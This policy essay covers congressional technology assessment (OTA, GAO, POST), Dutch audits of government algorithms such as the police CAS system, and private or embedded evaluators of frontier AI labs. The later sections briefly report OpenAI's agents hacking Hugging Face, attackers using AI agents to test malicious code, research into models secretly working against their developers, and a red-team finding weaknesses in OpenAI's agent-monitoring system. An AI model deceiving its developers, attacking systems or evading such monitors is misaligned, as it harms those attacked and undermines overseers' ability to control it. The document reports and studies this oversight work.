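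OTA's defenders said nobody else did its job. Senator Daniel Inouye described GAO's staff as auditors and accountants, not scientists, and said the Congressional Research Service was busy with members' requests. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University later pointed out that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, usually produce a recommendation that all their experts can accept, whereas many legislators want to see the options and choose for themselves. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving most of OTA's money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm the research service, and the transfer did not become law.

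Later events suggest that OTA did not duplicate other bodies' work, as its defenders had argued. Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. GAO published its first technology assessment in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and had completed only 16 by April 2020. OTA had produced about 750 publications, although that number includes workshop proceedings and short papers. The complaint that OTA was slow is fairer, though it gave briefings and testimony while its long studies were under way.

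The Federation of American Scientists has a simpler explanation, that too few members ever used OTA. Only committee chairs could request studies, which fits this explanation. Closing the office saved about $22 million a year, a trivial sum for the federal government, and members who depended on its work would probably have fought harder to keep it. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen OTA just by funding it.

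### GAO's technology team

In 2019 GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team at Congress's direction. GAO planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140, and it now has over 100 full-time staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program*. They include scientists, engineers and data specialists. Comparing that number with OTA's 143 staff overstates the team's capacity for technology assessment, because GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)* lists other duties, such as overseeing federal research programmes and writing guides to managing complex projects.

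In October 2024, the team published an assessment of how companies train and deploy generative AI. It covered how developers test their models for vulnerabilities and the limits of that testing, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an entry in the database of a European network of parliamentary technology offices. The newest publication, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), came out on 20 November. It describes an attacker with little skill who used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into poorly protected devices, and another attacker who had several AI agents test malicious code against security products.

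These assessments take a long time. Congress wanted the first, on using fingerprints and similar data at the border, by June 2002 and got it five months late. The cybersecurity assessment seems to have taken about a year and a half. GAO numbers its projects roughly in order, and this one's number comes just after the number for Dodaro (2025), testimony that GAO's head at the time gave in April 2025. The more recent of the two attacks in the assessment's summary dates from June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

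GAO's budget is also vulnerable to cuts. A 2025 House proposal would have forced it to cut at least 2,200 people, or 63% of its workforce, and Gene Dodaro warned that this would undo its growth in science and technology, MeriTalk reported. The cuts since then have been much smaller. GAO says its fiscal 2027 request would pay for 3,210 staff, about a tenth fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024.

### Scientists on loan to Congress

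Fellowships put a specialist in a legislator's office. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run the best-known programme since 1973. A fellow typically spends a year working for one member or committee, which does not have to pay the fellow. Scientific societies, such as the American Physical Society, pay for many of the fellows. TechCongress, a newer programme for technologists, gets most of its money from charitable foundations.

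A fellow can read a draft bill in the morning and explain its technical mistakes that afternoon, so the advice is much more likely to arrive in time than a published study. But the fellow works for one office, often one party's, and other members may never see the advice. The office also loses most of what the fellow has learned about Congress at the end of the year, unless it offers the fellow a permanent job.

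Who pays for fellowships matters more in AI than in most fields. Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was placing AI fellows in Congress with money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. It also reported that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were among the companies helping to pay for AI fellows through AAAS. Fellows answer to the office they join, but even without giving them instructions, a funder can shape the advice Congress gets by choosing which kind of expert to pay for. Congress could avoid this at little cost by paying for the fellowships itself.

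### Britain's shorter reports

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with charitable donations, and Parliament has funded it since 1993. Its board includes members of both houses and outside experts. Like OTA, it avoids recommendations and has outsiders review its work, but it is far smaller, and its main product is a briefing of about four pages, called a POSTnote. Doctoral students on three-month placements write many of these, often with funding from public research councils.

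A briefing of that length can explain a technology and the main disagreements about it, but has little room for work like OTA's on polygraphs, where staff had to judge dozens of studies one by one. But any member of either house can read one before a debate, and legislators have less reason to cut the budget of a small, cheap office. If OTA closed because too few members used it, POST's short briefings may be part of the reason it has lasted.

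### Whether a year is too long

Legislators cannot learn what the newest AI model can do from a study that takes a year. Britain's AI Security Institute published test results for Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. OTA could not have tested the model itself, because the 1972 law forbids it to run laboratories or test facilities. If Congress reopened the office under that law, its staff would probably have to rely on tests by others.

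But many of the questions before Congress will outlast any particular model. OTA's 1983 arithmetic about false accusations still holds, and it applies equally to software that searches benefit claims for fraud. A careful study of who should pay when an AI agent damages another company's systems, or of how far to trust a developer's safety tests, could remain useful for years. Brooks also had Congress delay the Defense Department's plan to allow time for his study. Congress would find it harder to delay a new AI model, since the company usually decides when to release it.

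Congress has tried faster formats for urgent questions. GAO publishes two-page explainers, and its technology team advises congressional offices directly. Dodaro told senators that the team had provided over 90 of these technical consultations. The National Academy of Public Administration studied the problem for Congress in 2019 and recommended that the Congressional Research Service provide more quick advice. It also recommended a science adviser for Congress, who would watch for new technologies and help committees recruit their own experts.

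The October bill would replace OTA with a Congressional Office of Technology, which would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Its sponsors are the Republican Jay Obernolte and four Democrats, including Don Beyer and the lead sponsor, Mark Takano. In Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Takano says that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future". Similar bills have failed, and this one had only about two months to pass before the congressional session ended.

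The deadline would help with the old complaint about slowness, but staff can give a good answer in two weeks only on a subject they have already studied, so the office would also need enough people to do long studies. The bill provides no money, and the most recent request for a revived OTA was $6 million. At OTA's spending per employee in its last full year, adjusted to 2019 prices, that would have paid for about 26 people, and it would pay for fewer now.

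The bill suggests that some staff could be scientists and engineers on leave for up to a year from universities, research groups or industry. They would bring current knowledge, which an office with a two-week deadline would badly need. But if they came from AI companies and expected to return, Congress would again get advice from people with a stake in the answer.

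## State audit offices that examine government's own AI

OTA mostly explained technologies that Congress might have to legislate on. State audit offices, which report to parliament on government's spending and programmes, examine technology already in government use, including software that assesses benefit claims or suggests where the police should patrol. The Netherlands Court of Audit has published some of the most detailed audits of such software. In 2022 it examined nine Dutch government algorithms and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. The police kept using one of the six for another three and a half years.

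### From accounts to algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit audits 13 ministries, which together issue 26 annual reports, according to its *Our insight into public money and government performance* (2025). The law protects offices like this from the people they audit, so a minister cannot dismiss the Dutch Court's board members, or the heads of GAO and Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), over an unwelcome report. The Dutch board members hold their posts until they retire, the head of GAO serves a single 15-year term, and the head of the NAO serves a single ten-year term.

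Audit offices also have a legal right to see government records, which outsiders have to ask for. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities about software that scores welfare recipients for risk. Only Rotterdam gave them the model, its source code and its training data, after records requests and months of negotiation.

In an audit of accounts, the auditor compares figures with rules that set how much error is acceptable. For example, the Dutch justice ministry's executive agencies accounted for €4.37 billion in 2025. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), found that about €196 million of this, or 4.5%, broke the spending rules or lacked proof that it had followed them. This was over the limit, so the Court gave a negative opinion.

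No such limit exists for algorithms. An auditor looking at software that checks passport photos has to work out what counts as a mistake, whether some groups suffer more mistakes than others, and whether anyone at the agency would notice. Auditors had few guidelines for this, as *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* explains, and the Dutch government had no set of basic requirements. The Court therefore wrote its own in 2021 in consultation with government organisations, drawing on privacy law, existing guidelines and an international standard for information security.

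The framework covers four areas, with ethical principles running through all of them:

- Governance: whether the organisation has set a purpose for the algorithm, reviews its risks at fixed times, monitors it, and has written agreements with any supplier.
- Model and data: whether staff can explain how the algorithm works, whether the data suit the task, and whether anyone checks for bias, meaning systematic errors that affect particular people or groups.
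- Privacy: whether the organisation uses only the personal data it needs and has assessed the risks to the people concerned.
- IT management: who can see the data or change the code, whether the system logs changes, and whether people lose access when they leave.

### Nine algorithms

The Court found candidates through its 2021 inventory of government algorithms, other inventories, press reports and its own audit teams. It chose algorithms that had a large effect on citizens or businesses and seemed likely to cause problems, and it sought a range of policy fields and techniques. Because the Court selected for risk, the failure rate of two in three does not apply to Dutch government algorithms in general. The Algemene Rekenkamer's full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), warns against generalizing from the results.

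| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to addresses | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Flags welfare payments for councils to check | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores applications for Covid support by risk | Failed, mainly on IT management |
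| Benefits department | Assesses claims for rent allowance | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension claims | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed in several areas |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreigner | Failed in several areas |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed in several areas |

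Seven of the nine systems were technically simple, such as decision trees that follow the rules in a law. The photo checker and the police system were more complex. Four of the simple systems could approve an application without an official, but neither complex system made decisions by itself. The audit therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a government lets a complex model make decisions.

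Every algorithm also had to be in use, which excluded pilots and systems that organisations had already stopped using. This ruled out a notorious model that the Court had at first selected. The benefits department used it from 2013 until July 2020 to choose which applications its staff should check by hand, and the data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory.

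For each risk in the framework, the auditors asked the organisation how it limited the risk and what documents could prove it. They interviewed staff and could usually look at the model itself. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then discussed the ratings with the whole team. The organisation could comment on the draft and send more evidence, and the auditors then rated everything again.

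They then judged how much risk remained. An ineffective safeguard meant a high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it, and a high risk on one of the main points was enough to fail the algorithm. This method tests whether an organisation has its algorithm under control, not how often the algorithm is wrong, so neither a pass nor a fail proves whether anyone was treated unfairly.

### Why six failed

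The most common problem was that organisations could not show that only the right staff could reach the data or change the algorithm. Six of the nine had this problem, and it was the main reason three of them failed. One of the three was the benefits department, whose system calculates €15.8 billion a year in allowances for 5.7 million households, according to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Poor access control is an ordinary IT fault, and the Court had been finding it across Dutch government for years.

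Two organisations had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. At the National Office for Identity Data, the contract for the photo-checking software contained no clear terms about the algorithm, so the office could not check whether the software still did its job. The office also did not know which features of a photo the software used, so it could not rule out that the software rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often.

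Most of the organisations did not check for bias, and the auditors noticed that the organisations did not always have the expertise to check. The check is simple in principle, since it compares an algorithm's results for different groups of people. It is still needed when an algorithm leaves out nationality, because other information can stand in for nationality. Sometimes an algorithm needs that other information. The amount of a Dutch state pension, for instance, depends on how many years a person has lived or worked in the country.

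Some organisations assumed that an algorithm was working properly as long as it produced no error messages. They did not compare its inputs with its outputs, so a citizen's case could disappear without anyone noticing.

The Enterprise Agency's Covid scheme had some sensible protections. The algorithm approved low-risk applications by itself, and those businesses received their money within five days. It could not reject applications, and it passed high-risk ones to an official with a note of any missing or contradictory information. But the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it granted, so it could not tell whether its decisions were right.

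All three algorithms that passed were simple, and their owners had done fairly routine work to keep them reliable. For example, the agency that sends traffic fines had a written agreement with the vehicle registry on service quality and regularly checked for disruptions.

The Court did not want ministers to respond by switching algorithms off. Without its old risk model, the benefits department needed more people to check applications. The Court recommended written agreements with suppliers, better IT management, continuous checks for bias, and closer attention to algorithms at public bodies outside the ministries. It had already made the first two recommendations in 2021.

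### The police system that predicted crime

The Crime Anticipation System (CAS) was meant to help local police teams decide where to patrol. *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes how it worked. CAS divided a team's area into 125-metre squares. For each square, it counted the crimes of a given type in or near it over 12 weeks, and the known suspects of that type of crime who lived nearby. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, turned these counts into the probability of another such crime in the near future. Staff then looked at a map of the riskiest squares and times, added what they knew from other sources, and recommended where to send officers.

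A team could use CAS for up to four types of crime. In late 2022, 160 teams used it for burglary and theft from homes, and 71 for young people causing a nuisance.

The Court found that the police had not assessed the system's effect on privacy or checked it for bias. They had also collected more data than they needed, including nationality, although CAS did not use it in its calculations.

The justice minister argued that the audit's findings looked worse than they were. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2022), in *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)*, told parliament that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as fully effective, and that most of the others existed but the police had not documented them well enough. The justice inspectorate had read the code in 2021 and found it clear, though it gave no opinion on the problems that the Court later raised. The minister saw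 no need to switch CAS off, but asked the police for another bias check and accepted that indirect discrimination could not be ruled out.

By November the minister had a stronger objection, which was that the Court had tested CAS against the EU's general data protection law, while a separate Dutch law governs police data. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2022), in *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)*, said that it was impossible to predict what the auditors would have concluded under the right law, and that the police did not think that law required a privacy assessment for CAS. This casts doubt on the Court's finding about the missing assessment, but it matters much less for the findings on bias and access to the system, because any careful owner of such software would want to check both, whichever privacy law applied.

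The two sides also disagreed about how biased the data were likely to be. If police patrol an area more, they see more crime there, and a system that learns from what they see will send them back. The minister said CAS avoided this by relying mainly on reports from the public. That is a reasonable answer for burglary, which victims often report, but probably a weaker one for drug dealing. CAS also counted known suspects, and who the police know as suspects depends partly on where they have looked.

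The police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025. The newspaper NRC reported that they had dropped it quietly, and a member of parliament asked why. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, the new justice minister, Van Weel (2026), answered that the system no longer met current standards and that fixing it would take more effort than it was worth. Some teams had found it useful, but after ten years it was still unclear exactly what CAS added to police work.

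Van Weel attributed the decision to the police's own quality checks and did not mention the Court. The audit may still have contributed, since it had raised similar problems in 2022 and prompted the police to set up a working group on them. But any effect it had was slower than that of press reporting in another case. In 2023, immediately after critical reporting by the news site Follow the Money, the police stopped using an algorithm that predicted who would become violent, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Police stop algorithm that predicts who will use force in future* (2023).

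### Counting the government's AI

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI systems, and all of them replied. They listed 433 systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments. Most organisations (88%) used three systems or fewer.

The organisations had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of the systems, and often did not know whether a system worked as intended. Only 5%, or about 22 systems, appeared in the public Algorithm Register, so citizens would have learned little from it about whether AI had played a part in a decision.

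The organisations reported all these figures themselves, and the Court suspected that they had a reason to play down the risks, since the EU's AI Act puts stricter requirements on high-risk systems. Most organisations had put their systems in the lowest risk category. Van Noordt (2024), one of the Court's auditors, quoted one that had done so provisionally and said, "we expect we'll have to reclassify some systems." A count like this helps auditors find systems to examine, but only an audit can show whether a system is as harmless as its owner believes.

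The Court has also examined algorithms in its yearly audits since 2022. For 2025 it chose algorithms at customs and the police, as Duisenberg and Smolenaars told parliament. The police algorithm, iTrechter, compares data from sensors, such as motorway cameras that read number plates, with profiles of criminal behaviour. When a vehicle matches a profile, officers decide whether to act on the match, and they need further grounds for suspicion before they can use their powers.

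The auditors checked iTrechter against 48 risks and found that the police had most of them wholly or partly under control. A prosecutor must approve each profile, and no profile can run for more than a year. But the police had again not carried out a privacy assessment, and this time the Algemene Rekenkamer said the law plainly required one. The software was so old that it might fail beyond repair, and the police had been trying to replace it for five years.

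The motorway team also kept no record of how many matches officers had followed up or how many of those had led to anything. CAS had a similar weakness, which is serious because without such figures nobody can judge whether the benefits justify stopping innocent drivers.

### The American and British audits

GAO published a framework for auditing AI in June 2021, five months after the Dutch one. It gives auditors questions to ask and procedures to follow on governance, data, performance and monitoring. The two frameworks cover mostly the same topics, but GAO's best-known AI audits since then have looked across many agencies instead of testing individual algorithms.

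In December 2023, GAO reported on the lists of AI uses that federal agencies have to publish. Twenty of the 23 agencies it reviewed had about 1,200 current or planned uses between them. Fifteen of those 20 had given incomplete or inaccurate information, and GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Another audit that month found that the Defense Department had not defined its AI workforce, so it could not say how many AI specialists it had or needed. In July 2025, GAO reported that AI uses at 11 agencies had almost doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, had risen from 32 to 282.

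Britain's National Audit Office relied on a survey for its main report on government's use of AI, published in March 2024. Of the 87 public bodies that answered, 37% were using AI, usually for only one or two purposes, and about 70% were testing or planning it. About 70% also said a lack of skills was holding them back.

The American and British reports give parliaments a much wider view than an audit of nine algorithms could. They are also easier to staff, because checking a list or running a survey takes less technical knowledge than examining a model. But they would not have revealed that an agency did not understand its own photo checker. The Dutch approach of counting systems and then testing a few of the riskiest seems better, if the office can find people to do the testing.

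### Who does the work

Auditing an algorithm requires knowledge of management, privacy law, data science and IT security, and few auditors know all four. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, describes how the Court puts specialists from these fields on one team. One specialist's finding often explains something that puzzled another. For example, an organisation that does not monitor an algorithm's performance usually has no evidence about errors or bias for the data scientist to examine.

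The auditors also spend a lot of time explaining the framework to IT administrators and working out which systems and suppliers are involved. The organisations they audit can be short of staff too, and one was trying to finish more than fifty privacy assessments with a small team. There is no standard way of dealing with bias, so the data scientist has to judge whether a method is good enough.

GAO can draw on the large science and technology team that also advises Congress. Smaller offices have shared the work of developing methods. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a joint guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, in 2020 and updated it in 2023. It explains the main risks at each stage, from the choice of data to daily use, and includes a spreadsheet listing the questions an auditor should ask and the documents to request.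 An office that uses the guide still needs staff who can understand those documents.

Audit offices have an advantage in recruiting such people because they do not have to train or test frontier models. Many of the faults the Dutch audit found could be spotted without knowledge of machine learning. An experienced IT auditor can find out who is able to change a program, and a good data scientist can compare error rates between groups without having worked at an AI laboratory.

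### Late, at arm's length and without the power to compel

If auditors wait until a system is in use, the important choices have already been made, and sometimes the harm has already been done. In February 2026, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported on an algorithm that helps the probation service assess who is likely to reoffend, in about 44,000 cases a year. The justice inspectorate had found that the algorithm was wrong 20% of the time, with errors going back to 2018. Judges use the service's reports when sentencing. An audit before the launch might have prevented some of this, but auditors who help to design a system cannot later audit it independently. A good compromise is for auditors to publish their questions in advance, so that agencies can test themselves. The Dutch government has said that it would base its own rules for algorithms partly on the Court's framework, according to the Tweede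 Kamer.

A service built on an outside company's frontier model is harder to audit than the photo checker was. The photo checker was fairly narrow software, and a better contract could have given the agency the information it lacked. The company that makes a frontier model keeps the training data and usually the model itself, so the agency has less to show an auditor. The auditor can still examine the contract, the agency's own tests and the records of how staff used the model's answers. Examining the model is a job for a body with access to the company, such as a regulator or a private auditor.

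The most obvious limit on state audit offices is that nobody has to obey them. In 2022 the Dutch minister for digitalisation took the Netherlands Court of Audit's criticism seriously and asked whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms that had failed its audit. The government's own information and privacy officers answered that it was. The Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the replies from the police and the migration directorate "worrying".

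An audit office can publish its findings, come back the next year, and give members of parliament something precise to ask about. In response to questions about CAS in 2022, the minister had to explain which data it used, how many teams relied on it and why nobody had assessed its effect on privacy. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen also say that organisations have given privacy a higher priority and documented their use of data much better after an audit. They work for the Court, so they are not neutral, but one would expect this sort of audit to improve documentation.

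Older problems have proved harder to fix. On 2 December 2026, the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported in *Rijksoverheid beschermt persoonlijke data Nederlandse burgers en bedrijven onvoldoende* (2026) that government registers, which hold the personal data behind most public services, were still not secure enough against disruption and misuse, and that citizens and businesses could not rely on their data being safe. The intelligence services have a similar problem with newer technology. In September, their watchdog, the CTIVD, found in *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026) that they were adopting AI faster than they were introducing the safeguards and staff training to go with it.

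## Private auditors under public supervision

State audit offices have a right to examine the software that government uses, but not the laboratories where companies build frontier models. Examining those laboratories takes specialists whom governments have struggled to hire. Some American legislators therefore want private organisations to do it, licensed and supervised by a public body. Leading AI companies already let a few outside evaluators into their offices, on terms the companies largely set. The United States has long relied on supervised private checking in accounting and aviation, and the record of both suggests that the supervisor needs considerable expertise of its own.

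### The case for private auditors

The US testing centre probably has about 30 staff, and the EU unit that evaluates models has about 40. A private auditor can pay whatever its income allows, make job offers within days, and replace an outdated test without a minister's approval. Several auditors can compete, and one can specialise in biological weapons while another studies hacking. If AI companies pay for the audits, taxpayers fund only the government staff needed to decide who may audit, set minimum standards and punish offenders. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, calls private auditors "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

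Private organisations have already gathered some of the expertise. METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether AI developers might lose control of their systems, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to an August 2026 post listed in its *Updates*. That is seven times the US centre's last regular yearly appropriation, although the money may have to last several years. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, almost as many people as the whole US centre probably employs.

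Aviation gives an idea of how much a government can save. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work it left to industry.

### The scheme in the Great American AI Act

The draft Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would apply the idea to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The scheme would work like this:

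1. The Commerce Department's testing centre licenses auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organisations.
2. Each large developer publishes a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft, and must then follow it.
3. The developer retains at least one licensed auditor and gives it "sufficient access" to company materials.
4. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
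5. The auditor reports to the centre and can refer violations to the US attorney general. State attorneys general can choose to receive the reports too.
6. The centre can revoke an auditor's licence for a serious failure of independence, obsolete methods or breaking the rules.

The developer would presumably pay for the audit, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the developer as retaining the auditor and mentions no public fund. The centre could also charge auditors and large developers fees to help fund supervision.

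A developer that broke its own framework could face fines of up to $1 million a day but, as Transformer points out, it would not have to carry out its auditor's recommendations. If an auditor concluded that a company's safeguards against biological weapons were too weak, the company could apparently keep them, as long as it had not promised stronger ones in its framework. The finding would still go to the centre and perhaps to several state attorneys general. The draft also preserves product liability claims, so the finding might come up in court if the model later caused harm.

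The auditor would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model it had audited. American accountants have no such general immunity, and investors have sued them for large sums after frauds. Immunity would let a small nonprofit audit a model whose failure could cost billions, but it would also remove a strong reason to be careful. The threat of losing its licence would have to keep the auditor careful instead, and that would work only if the centre could recognise a careless audit.

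Industry's main objection is that audits could expose trade secrets, a risk that Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, attributed to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. AI safety groups support the audits. The draft's restrictions on state laws put off most Democrats, and in July its sponsors introduced the part on audits and transparency separately, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Two of the three proposals before Congress in December would also rely on independent organisations.

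### Letting the industry regulate itself

The White House has considered giving the industry a larger role. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. This would build on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

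Clayton chaired the SEC, the stock market regulator, from 2017 to 2020, so he knows this form of regulation well. The SEC oversees FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. The industry funds FINRA, which sets its own pay. It has real power because the law requires nearly every broker who deals with the public to join, and the SEC must approve its rules. If membership of an AI body were voluntary, a company facing punishment could leave.

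Under the draft act, the government would choose the auditors and could set minimum standards. A self-regulatory body would let the companies write the standards that others would judge them by. Those standards would be well informed, because the companies employ most of the experts, but the companies would share an interest in keeping them cheap to meet.

American accountants regulated themselves for about 25 years. The big firms reviewed one another's work, and none of the largest ever received a failing report. Around the end of 2001, Deloitte gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, whose client Enron had just gone bankrupt after hiding huge debts. Andersen collapsed within months, and Congress replaced the industry's system with a public one.

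### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

AI companies have begun to accept embedded assessors, who work inside the company and can study training and internal use as well as the finished model. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

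Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside a bank, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot send its examiners away.

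METR began its largest assessment at Anthropic in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, staffing and computing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate could range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

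Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier study of four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, probably because competitors would especially want evidence on how a company speeds up its research.

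In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. The company refused to give the committee the full report. It accepted in White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Under the draft American act, an auditor would at least have to report to a public body, but a legislature in another country could still receive only a redacted version.

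METR has nevertheless publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic concluded in August that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". An outside auditor should report this kind of disagreement, and Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing it.

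### The four assessors at OpenAI

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced four narrower arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what each assessor will do.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
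| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, no payment |
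| Goodfire | Models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, some findings public |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each further request for access. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report, though Transluce can say publicly if this affected its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though embedded assessors are uniquely placed to examine those models. Those results will go instead to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

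Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the organisation's right to explain such limits as essential. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

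Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said conversations with staff matter because "They tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not already approved.

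Limited access can still produce useful results. Earlier in the autumn, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. But such a study depends on the company's invitation, and OpenAI could end the programme if the findings became too embarrassing.

### How public inspectors check accountants

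After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee the private firms that audit companies listed on the stock market. The firms kept their clients, but people who understand auditing now inspect them regularly. The board can also set standards, fine firms and bar them from auditing listed companies.

The board is a nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC, so civil service pay limits do not apply. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds it, with larger companies paying more. Its chair long earned about $673,000 a year and its other members about $547,000, more than the president of the United States. In 2025 it had a budget of about $400 million and around 900 staff, a total cost of roughly $440,000 per employee. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies a similar cost for each extra employee at the AI testing centre.

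Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. In 2023 they found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and for the four biggest firms it fell from 26% to 20%.

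The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these figures overstate the failure rate for audits in general. A failed inspection also does not mean that the client's accounts were wrong. Even so, more than 20 years after Enron, firms that had trained staff and detailed standards, and could be sued, often did too little work. Auditors of frontier AI would start with far less agreement about what a good audit involves.

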